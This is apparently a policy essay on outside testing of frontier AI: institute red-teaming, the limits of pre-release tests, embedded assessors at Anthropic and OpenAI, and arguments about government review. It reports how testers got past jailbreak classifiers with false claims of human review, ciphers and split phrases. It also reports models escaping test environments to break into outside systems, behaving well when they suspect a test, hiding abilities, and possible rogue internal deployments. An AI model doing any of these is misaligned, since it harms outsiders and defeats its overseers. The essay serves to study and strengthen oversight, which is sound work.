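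Both institutes attacked Anthropic's classifiers, filters that try to detect jailbreaks, before and after the company deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers got past an early version of the classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the exchange. They also evaded detection by hiding requests in ciphers or splitting a harmful phrase into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the first flaw and improved its detection of disguised requests. After another jailbreak, it restructured the whole safeguard system, because a patch would have left similar attacks open.

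Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in looking cooperative, but CAISI (2025) confirmed that its tests had led to concrete security improvements. OpenAI had also run more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, so someone else might have found some of the flaws AISI found. The case for CAISI's contribution is stronger because OpenAI had already released ChatGPT Agent with the two flaws in it, and CAISI exploited them by combining traditional hacking with attacks on AI models, two specialisms that few teams have together.

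The ChatGPT Agent case fits less well with the British government's description of testing. When the *Trends Report* came out, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said testing meant working with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used" (UK government). That describes the work on GPT-5 quite well, but customers were already using ChatGPT Agent when CAISI broke into it, and some of the flaws in Anthropic's classifiers were also found after deployment.

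### Has a test ever delayed a release?

Neither company mentions a delay in its account. When companies have held models back, they have given other reasons. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview based on its own judgement of the model's cyber abilities. News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra broke on 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its finding about unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI attributed the decision to internal tests. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 earlier that year followed intervention by the American government, so neither is an example of a company responding to an institute's findings.

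The institutes have tested dozens of models over three years, and no release is known to have been delayed as a result. This is fairly strong evidence that they rarely delay releases, but weaker evidence that they have no influence before release. Most of the flaws they have described were in filters, which a company can often repair in a few days, and a quick repair is better for everyone than a delay. A dangerous ability in the model itself would be a harder test of the arrangement.

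AISI does not ask for the power to cause delays. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes that the institute help the industry develop standards, and says it does not want to "mandate requirements". If a company goes ahead against AISI's advice, the public may never hear about the disagreement.

### Why influence is hard to measure

If AISI privately reports a flaw to a company before launch, customers can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw or ignored the report. If the company ignored it, customers may not find out until someone exploits the flaw.

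Even with full access to the reports, it would be hard to tell which changes AISI caused. A company that adds a filter after hearing from AISI may already have planned to add it. A company may also fix problems before testing because it expects AISI to look for them, so testing can work even when the testers find nothing. Economists face a similar problem with tax audits, which work partly by making people who are never audited more honest. They can sometimes solve it by having people audited at random and comparing the groups. Nobody can do that here, because there are only a few frontier companies and all of them know they may be tested.

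The published cases are also a skewed sample. A responsible tester won't publish a working attack until the company has fixed the flaw, so most published flaws have been fixed. Ministers and institutes like to describe successes, and companies like to describe quick repairs. The September 2025 accounts are good evidence that testing can improve safeguards, but they don't show what share of findings companies act on. A count of the serious flaws each institute reported, and how many companies fixed before release, would show much more without describing any attacks.

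### A letter to the prime minister

AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes: helping companies fix flaws and helping governments understand the risks. AISI's letter to Andy Burnham of 29 November 2026 is the clearest public example of the second.

The next day, Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs, according to the transcript one of them published (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the first, de Zoete and Burnikell told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they concluded, again with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability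 to oversee and control them".

Burnham then set out four principles. Humans should keep control of AI at every level, and developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly embedded in the companies, should check how developers manage the risks. Governments should try to maximise AI's benefits while keeping powerful models away from bad actors. He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency, The Straits Times reports.

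The letter can't have produced all this by itself, because it arrived only the day before. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He told the MPs that his intervention also came from conversations with other leaders and with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some of those companies had told him intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, pointed out that a committee report from two weeks earlier contained many of the same principles. The letter most likely put AISI's existing advice into quotable form.

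A prime minister who hears from AI companies that their technology is dangerous has to wonder whether they are exaggerating its power or seeking rules that suit them. AISI has tested the models itself and has nothing to sell, so its agreement makes the warning more credible. However, the passages Burnham read are a judgement about where the whole field is heading, not a report of tests on any particular model, and no company had to change anything because of them.

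Parliament has had more trouble getting AISI's attention. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), which Byrne chairs, asked in July to meet the institute. The request was still unconfirmed in September, when the committee wrote to de Zoete asking for urgent arrangements. Burnham's reorganisation of the government that summer may explain part of the delay.

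## What does a test just before release miss?

A test in the last days before release comes too late to prevent harm the model does while only the company is using it. It covers one version of the model with one set of tools, and the company may soon change both. The model may also behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. In response, companies have begun letting outside assessors work in their offices, though the terms vary widely.

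Claude Mythos 5 shows how much a test just before release can leave unknown. Before Anthropic released the model in June 2026, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, partly from information that Anthropic supplied, that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment may well have been right, but a test of software skills could give little warning of what happened a month later, when agents running on Mythos 5 acted against outsiders during AISI's hacking challenge.

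### Harm before release

By the time outsiders test a model, the company may already rely on it to write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models. A model meant only for internal use may never get a pre-release test.

Several incidents in 2026 showed that this gap matters. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident and let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during cyber tests. Its staff had not noticed them at first. In August, news reports described a similar case at Meta (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

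None of these models had to reach a customer to do damage. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. But an outsider testing an earlier checkpoint might have missed the problem too, unless they also examined the environment the model ran in. Testing earlier can be dangerous because a model in mid-development may have fewer safeguards than the finished product, and all of these incidents happened during tests, as did AISI's own incident in July.

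The risk also exists outside tests. METR studied internal models at four companies in early 2026 and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that their agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

Internal use also affects the next model. If a company uses unreleased models to build their successors, one model's flaws could pass into the next before anyone outside the company has tested either. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026)).

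### The system changes after the test

A company can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or give it wider permissions the day after a test ends. A model with access to ten tools can use them in 1,023 combinations of one or more, before counting changes to its instructions, and testers can try only a few of these set-ups.

Agents also affect one another. In AISI's July challenge, some agents found and used messages that earlier agents had left, which a test of a single agent would not have revealed. Companies use models to grade other models during training, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a grader can be fooled, or might help another model hide its misbehaviour. Replacing a grader or a monitor can therefore make a system less safe even if the model that outsiders tested stays the same.

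Testers can't spend 20 business days on every change when companies release new models every few weeks. They could instead rerun a short set of tests after each change and investigate further if the results shift. But they can do this only if the company tells them about the change.

### What a clean result is worth

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

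Suppose a model never misbehaves in 100 independent test scenarios. By the rule of three, its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is probably below about 3%. Now suppose that in 96 of the scenarios the model thinks it might be in a test, and that it always behaves well when it thinks so. Only the other four scenarios show how it acts when it suspects nothing. A model that misbehaved in 53% of such cases would still pass all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate when it suspects nothing rises from about 3% to 53%.

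In the worst case, a model suspects it is being tested and changes its behaviour. But it may also dismiss the suspicion, or believe it is being tested and act no differently. Testers therefore need to know how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour. They could compare obvious tests with realistic ones, but this becomes harder as the model recognises more of the realistic tests.

When a model suspects it is being tested, bad behavior is stronger evidence than good behavior, because a model that misbehaves then may well do so when it doesn't suspect a test. However, it may have misbehaved because it decided that nobody real could get hurt. Suspicion also affects tests of ability less than tests of behavior, because a success shows the ability whatever the model believes. A low score is more doubtful, since researchers have shown that models can hide dangerous abilities during an evaluation.

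Tests of behaviour can also fail for other reasons. Charnock and colleagues describe "Hacker-Opus", an Anthropic model that pursues whatever earns it a high score in training. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

One remedy is to examine records of how models behave in ordinary work inside the company. These records cover real tasks, so testers don't have to invent convincing situations, though a model may still sometimes mistake a real task for a test. The records are also among the most sensitive material a company has, and most outside testers have never seen them.

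### The case for assessors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside experts get much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually by working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues argue that this lets the experts check what AI agents are allowed to do inside the company and what happens after an alarm.

In a March 2026 pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In one case, changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider who could only send prompts to the model would have had almost no chance of finding it.

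In the second, less encouraging example, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Working on site helped, but it did not guarantee access to the most important evidence. OpenAI answered questions and the investigators could ask for more complete records, but they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

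Working on site can also be safer for the company. A remote tester needs login details that a spy could steal, whereas an assessor in the office can use the company's own computers and leave the data there. European Central Bank inspectors work this way, with lockable rooms and read-only access to a bank's systems. But assessors in the office can overhear things, and employees may tell them more in conversation than in writing. Charnock and colleagues suggest making assessors wait before they can join a competitor, as some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

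Companies also have reason to be cautious because assessors who find wrongdoing may hold records that a court can demand. A judge ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, companies that invite them take on a risk that more secretive rivals avoid. Assessments also take up the time of scarce experts who might otherwise be testing models before release.

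### Seven questions to settle first

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a company and its assessors need to answer, and recommend an approach to each.

1. **What can the assessors examine?** At a minimum, they should look at the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models remain aligned throughout training and use.
2. **How do they gather information?** They can test systems, talk to staff and read documents. Most assessments need all three, since a document may describe a monitor that works differently in practice.
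3. **How long do they stay?** The visit can have a fixed or flexible length, or the assessors can stay permanently. The paper favours a continuous presence because the systems keep changing.
4. **When do they investigate?** The company may choose the time, or the parties may agree on regular, event-based or unannounced assessments. Serious incidents and major changes should prompt a targeted investigation.
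5. **What are the terms?** The two sides should agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection. A company that refuses a request for information should explain why.
6. **What do they publish?** Options range from nothing to a detailed report. The paper recommends a detailed one at least every three months, with a narrow right for the company to remove sensitive information.
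7. **Who hears about a serious problem?** A named senior employee should be responsible for the response, and unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, the gravest should go to a government if everything else fails.

Keeping assessors at a company permanently, as recommended, would deal with changes after release better than any pre-release test could. It would also make their independence harder to keep, because assessors who share an office with the same people for years may come to see things as they do.

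### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders who have seen that information can report their conclusions instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

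This improves on METR's earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have removed any passage or blocked publication, but it did neither.

Deeper access came with more redaction. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible concern in a report on how quickly it makes progress. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered and describe the kind of evidence removed. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they are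 now relying on METR as well as Anthropic.

There is some evidence that this trust is deserved. On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider without access to non-public data would have found it hard to argue this with any confidence.

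### Four assessors at OpenAI

The agreements OpenAI announced in November are narrower than the access Sam Altman promised in September, shortly after Anthropic made its own commitment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms, and Apollo Research and Transluce have published their own accounts.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
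| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; a second study of monitoring is planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, with freedom to set priorities within it | Findings appear after OpenAI removes confidential information |
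| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information |
| Goodfire | Problems in training, using the internal activity of models | Researchers work inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some lessons made public |

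The assessors' access is deep in places. Apollo can follow a problem through training, and METR can look for failures in the training run that OpenAI's own monitors missed. But each assessor sees only the part of the company that its agreement covers, so all four may miss a problem that spans several parts. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will publish what it requested and what it received. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

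Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction weakens the case for the whole exercise, because a pre-release test may never reach these models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will read them, but customers and governments won't.

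Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are also restricted. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from false gossip, but it also lets the company block a true but awkward remark that Apollo cannot establish independently. Apollo can, however, reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Critics complained that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal messaging. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen over time.

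Employees may be reluctant to speak to outside assessors. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal until then. They have an obvious grievance, and this is only their side of the dispute. But if staff believe the warning, even wrongly, assessors who rely on them to be candid have a problem.

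In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that a company broke its own rules, because nobody can exploit that information and the delay only keeps it from the public.

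Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, so it is too soon to compare results. The agreements could still be expanded, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Money and friendship

METR relies on donations, but companies supply it with model access and the associated computing (METR). Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. These arrangements avoid the usual problem of an auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee. They create a milder problem, because an assessor's work is much less valuable without access.

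Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which gives it a conflict of interest that a nonprofit doesn't have, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

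Personal ties are harder to remove than financial ones. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

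Seven weeks after his essay, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which counts against the view that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. But this doesn't affect the point about authority, because Anthropic can ignore METR's criticism and need not invite it back.

### Could a government do the same?

Governments have long sent inspectors into companies. Charnock and colleagues cite banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors. Nothing about AI prevents officials from working inside companies in the same role as METR's staff. AISI already tests companies' internal monitors by attacking them, so it has people who could do this work.

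Placing six specialists at each of five companies would take 30 people, and AISI has only a little more than 100 technical staff for all its work. It would also need to persuade American companies to admit a permanent team from a foreign government, only months after the White House asked those companies to stop sharing new models with AISI. CAISI is closer to the companies but has a much smaller budget.

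With a suitable law behind it, a government team could still demand documents and interviews, and could stay even if the company wanted it to leave. Private assessors have to negotiate each of these powers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could let a company withdraw before the findings come out. Such clauses may encourage nervous companies to take part, but would protect the ones with the most to hide.

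Officials with security clearances could also spot dangerous weapons research or signs of a foreign spy in a model's records that METR's staff might overlook. This matters less for the current assessments, which address questions about how models behave.

The weakest point of private assessment is accountability. OpenAI chose its four assessors, and it must approve each member of Transluce's team. It has good reasons to screen people for security, but a company that can reject individuals can also avoid its toughest critics. The public has no say in who does the work and can't replace assessors who do it badly. Government officials, by contrast, answer to ministers and legislators, though imperfectly.

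However, officials might tell the public less than private assessors would. Bank examiners generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential, whereas METR published a disagreement with Anthropic within weeks of gaining access. A government could therefore leave much of the daily work to private assessors and place a few officials beside them, with the right to see unredacted findings and follow up on any the company ignored. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee, but its published terms include no way to then take it to a public body.

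## What are the arguments against government review before release?

Opponents of government review often think that officials would review models badly or use the review for other purposes. Few of them think that frontier models are harmless. Eight of their objections deserve an answer, as does the alternative that many of them prefer, which is review by licensed private auditors.

### It delays useful products

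In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order that, according to CyberScoop, would have set up a 90-day testing regime for frontier models. He said he worried about competition with China. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the last-minute push against the order, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting. The order Trump signed in June allows up to 30 days.

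Even a 30-day review is long by the industry's standards. In autumn 2026 Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. If officials reviewed models one at a time, those four would take 120 days, and at that pace the queue would keep growing. If they reviewed them in parallel, the company would have two or three models under review at any time. Each model would be released up to a month late, but new ones would come out as often as before.

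Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI at the time, points out in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. Review is therefore more expensive for a company when it delays only that company than when it delays all of its rivals equally. If the period lasts four months, a company that waits a month while its rivals release freely loses a quarter of it. If every rival waits just as long, they also catch up a month later, and the company loses much less.

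A month's review delays a better product for all customers, including some who need it for defence. Stout (2026) argues in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that security will depend on defensive AI spreading widely. AISI found that open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed ones after four to seven months, so a month's review could use up a seventh to a quarter of the time defenders have to prepare. Companies could let defenders use the model during the review, much as Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but officials don't always allow this. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic wanted to expand Glasswing and was stopped.

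Ball also argues that companies learn to improve their safeguards from large-scale use, which no review can reproduce. That is a good reason to release models in stages but a weaker reason to skip review, because some mistakes would do too much harm to risk making them in order to learn.

A review would delay a release less if it ran alongside the company's own final tests. However, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, American officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This lets officials test what customers will get, but it means the review starts late. Nolan also interprets the reported terms as limiting the company's own staff's access to the model during the review. This would reduce the risks of internal use, but it would slow down any company that uses its newest model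 to build the next one.

A month seems a reasonable price for checking a model that could help people attack hospitals, and too much for a minor update.

### Governments cannot keep up

Ball wrote in June that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had any frontier AI experience. CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic announced Mythos. Good testers can earn far more at a company, and the law limits how quickly an agency can hire people or buy computing power. Ball argued that without expertise, officials could not write a safety standard, and that they would refuse every request for a general release until they had one.

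The workload would be heavy. If five companies all released models at Google's autumn pace, about 12 models would be under review at once. AISI has a little more than 100 technical staff, so it could assign eight people to each model if they all did no other work. But many releases are variants of a model that testers already know, and a few days of automated tests may be enough for those.

AISI is also the best evidence that a government can recruit capable testers. Private testing organisations are no bigger than AISI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, and that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. The shortage of experts is therefore a problem for all outside testing, though private organisations can pay more and hire faster.

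Ball's prediction was too pessimistic, since companies were releasing new models every few weeks by the autumn. His description of CAISI was fairer, but its budget of about $10 million is a political choice. Congress could increase it tenfold and still spend less than the companies do on a single large data centre.

### It protects the largest companies

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the costs of a review much more easily than a startup can. Lyons was not surprised that Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023, since established companies have often welcomed regulation that keeps competitors out.

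How much review would burden startups depends on which companies it covers. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the lightest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The higher figure is 0.06% of a $1 billion training budget but 6% of a $10 million one. A rule that covers only the most capable models would spare most startups. Ball doubts that a threshold based on computing power would keep working, because an ability that takes enormous resources to train today will take far less in 18 months. A threshold based on capability would then cover small companies too. A small company whose model can break into a bank is as dangerous as a large one, so its size is a reason to help it pay for review, not to exempt it.

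The politics of the May order only partly fit the theory. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the most to gain from slowing their competitors, supported vetting, and the heads of Meta and xAI, which were trying to catch up, opposed it. But Meta could easily afford a review, so fixed costs can't explain Zuckerberg's opposition. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have supported vetting because they had seen what their newest models could do.

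Smaller companies have a stronger complaint about how the government made the rules. Nolan reports that officials presented their review framework to only a handful of companies in August 2026, and that the administration did not plan to publish it. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Publishing the rules and letting any developer volunteer a model for review would address much of this complaint.

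### People will mistake a pass for proof of safety

Lyons thinks a certificate would give "at most a false sense of security", because a model can fail in ways nobody has thought to look for. He asks how officials could certify a model as safe if developers can't eliminate hallucinations from their own models.

Testing can't prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, but it can reveal some of them. Lyons himself praises Anthropic for discovering the danger of Mythos through in-house tests. If a company's tests can reveal a dangerous ability, a government's tests can too.

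His warning is more convincing as a point about how people read the reports. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may take a favourable report on a few safeguards as an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in careful ones. A check can also satisfy the law without achieving much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

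Testers can reduce the danger by stating which version they tested, what they left out, and which changes would make the result obsolete. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Licensing makes this harder because the regulator must approve or refuse a model however uncertain the findings are, and people will remember the approval rather than the caveats. The problem would be worse if approval also protected the company from lawsuits, because people harmed by a flaw the testers missed might then get no compensation.

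### Testers who need access may go easy on companies

Brundage and colleagues worry that evaluators will avoid findings that could make them lose access to the next model. This pressure is hard to detect because a tester may soften a sentence or drop a line of inquiry without being asked to.

Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, makes the point more broadly in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). He welcomes the companies' openness about incidents but objects that it is "only based on their goodwill". Personal ties add to the concern. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation ended.

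AISI published an unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra while its access was in doubt, which is some evidence against capture, but this is only one case. A legal right of access would be a better protection because the tester would no longer have to please the company. Brundage and colleagues also suggest borrowing a rule from accounting. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, so that the company gains less by shutting out a critical tester.

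Neither measure would stop testers from hoping for a job at the company later. Waiting periods before testers can take such jobs help, but strict ones would shrink a very small pool of experts. Even so, a lenient tester who finds half the flaws is better than none, as long as nobody believes the tester found them all.

### Officials could use a review as leverage

Opponents most fear, with good reason, that officials could demand things that have nothing to do with safety, because a company couldn't earn money from a model until they were satisfied. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) imagines one administration asking for protections against cyberweapons and a later one asking a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

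His example is China, whose government began in 2022 by requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. After it added security assessments for chatbots, regulators gradually began to withhold approval until a model's answers conformed to "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. The comparison is limited because the Chinese state already controlled what publishers and websites could say, but it shows that a review can expand greatly without anyone replacing the original scheme.

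Leicht describes how this could happen more quietly in the United States. The National Security Agency would see a model first and have four weeks to consider it. Officials could delay the release without formally blocking it, by working slowly or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday, and the company would learn to keep them happy.

Loesel proposes voluntary testing by CAISI. But a company may not feel free to refuse a government that buys its products and controls its exports, and the American interventions of summer 2026 suggest that officials can hold back a model without a licensing law. Voluntary review also has no court-tested limits, so a statute could protect companies better if it restricted the review to a few named dangers, required published criteria and written reasons, and let the company release the model when the deadline passed. The Constitution may limit demands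 about what a model says. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to be in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned".

These protections would make abuse harder and more visible but would not eliminate it, because a company that wins in court a year later cannot recover the lost time. This objection is stronger when the reviewer has more power to stop a release.

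### The most worrying models escape

According to Nolan's sources, the American framework seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry U.S. officials. A strict U.S. review could then slow down the companies that cooperate without affecting the rest. It might even encourage customers to switch to an unreviewed model.

No American or British review can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. But dangerous abilities have so far tended to appear first in closed American models. As long as closed models stay ahead, a government that tests them gets several months' warning of what others will soon be able to download, and can use the time to repair its systems.

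Exempting domestic open-weight models from review is harder to defend. Leicht notes that anyone who downloads such a model can train out its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for these models. But if a test found one dangerous, the usual remedy for a closed model, a better filter, wouldn't work. Officials would have to either accept the danger or ask the company not to publish the model.

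Government review will cover only some frontier models until the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but Curi reports that some people consider this unlikely because the companies compete fiercely.

### The tester becomes a target

If a government office held every company's models, a thief who broke into it could steal them all, rather than just one company's. Critics can also point to the July 2026 incident, in which agents under test acted against outsiders, although AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

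Private testers have had similar failures. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's system during a test. According to Nolan, Irregular, the outside firm involved, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Thieves have also stolen AI research from at least two AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Testing powerful models is risky whoever does it, though each additional tester is one more organisation that can make a mistake.

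Theft is easier to guard against, because testers rarely need a copy of the model. The company can keep the weights on its own computers and let officials send in prompts or work on site. Anthropic and AISI have also tried software from OpenMined that runs in a protected part of a chip and lets both sides keep their test material secret from each other. So far they have used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

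### Private auditors under public rules

Many critics of government review would accept, or even prefer, having private organisations examine the companies under rules set by the state. The idea is also popular with lawmakers. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

An audit can mean anything from a short set of tests to permanent supervision, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels that readers can use to judge how far to trust the result. Their cost estimates are very rough.

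| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Carelessness, and company results chosen to look good | Secret training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
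| 3 | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; also inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The fourth is meant to be strict enough to verify a treaty between rival states, and they expect it to need government involvement, even though their plan is for private auditing.

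Ball, one of their many co-authors, proposes a practical way to begin. Each company already publishes a safety framework, as some American states require. Private bodies would check whether each company follows its framework and how it controls the use of AI to build better AI. A federal agency would license these bodies, perhaps one for cyber risks and another for biological ones. The government could make certification compulsory for the largest companies, or reward it with protection from some lawsuits or access to government contracts. Intelligence agencies would still test for the threats they know best.

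The auditors would examine the company rather than each model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had already recommended this approach for regulation. Companies produce many models, may soon update them every day, and take risks with some that they never release. Auditing the company continuously would cover all of these without making each release wait for review. Ball also expects that foreign governments would trust a private body more than a US government agency, which could spare companies a separate audit in every country.

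Ball concedes that his auditors would at first only check a company against its own promises. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, and that the companies are best placed to try. That is a fair reason to start with their promises, but even a careful check of a vague promise achieves little, and Stelling and colleagues found few measurable limits in the companies' frameworks. Ball also has an interest in the outcome, as a future OpenAI employee with ties to Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of auditing.

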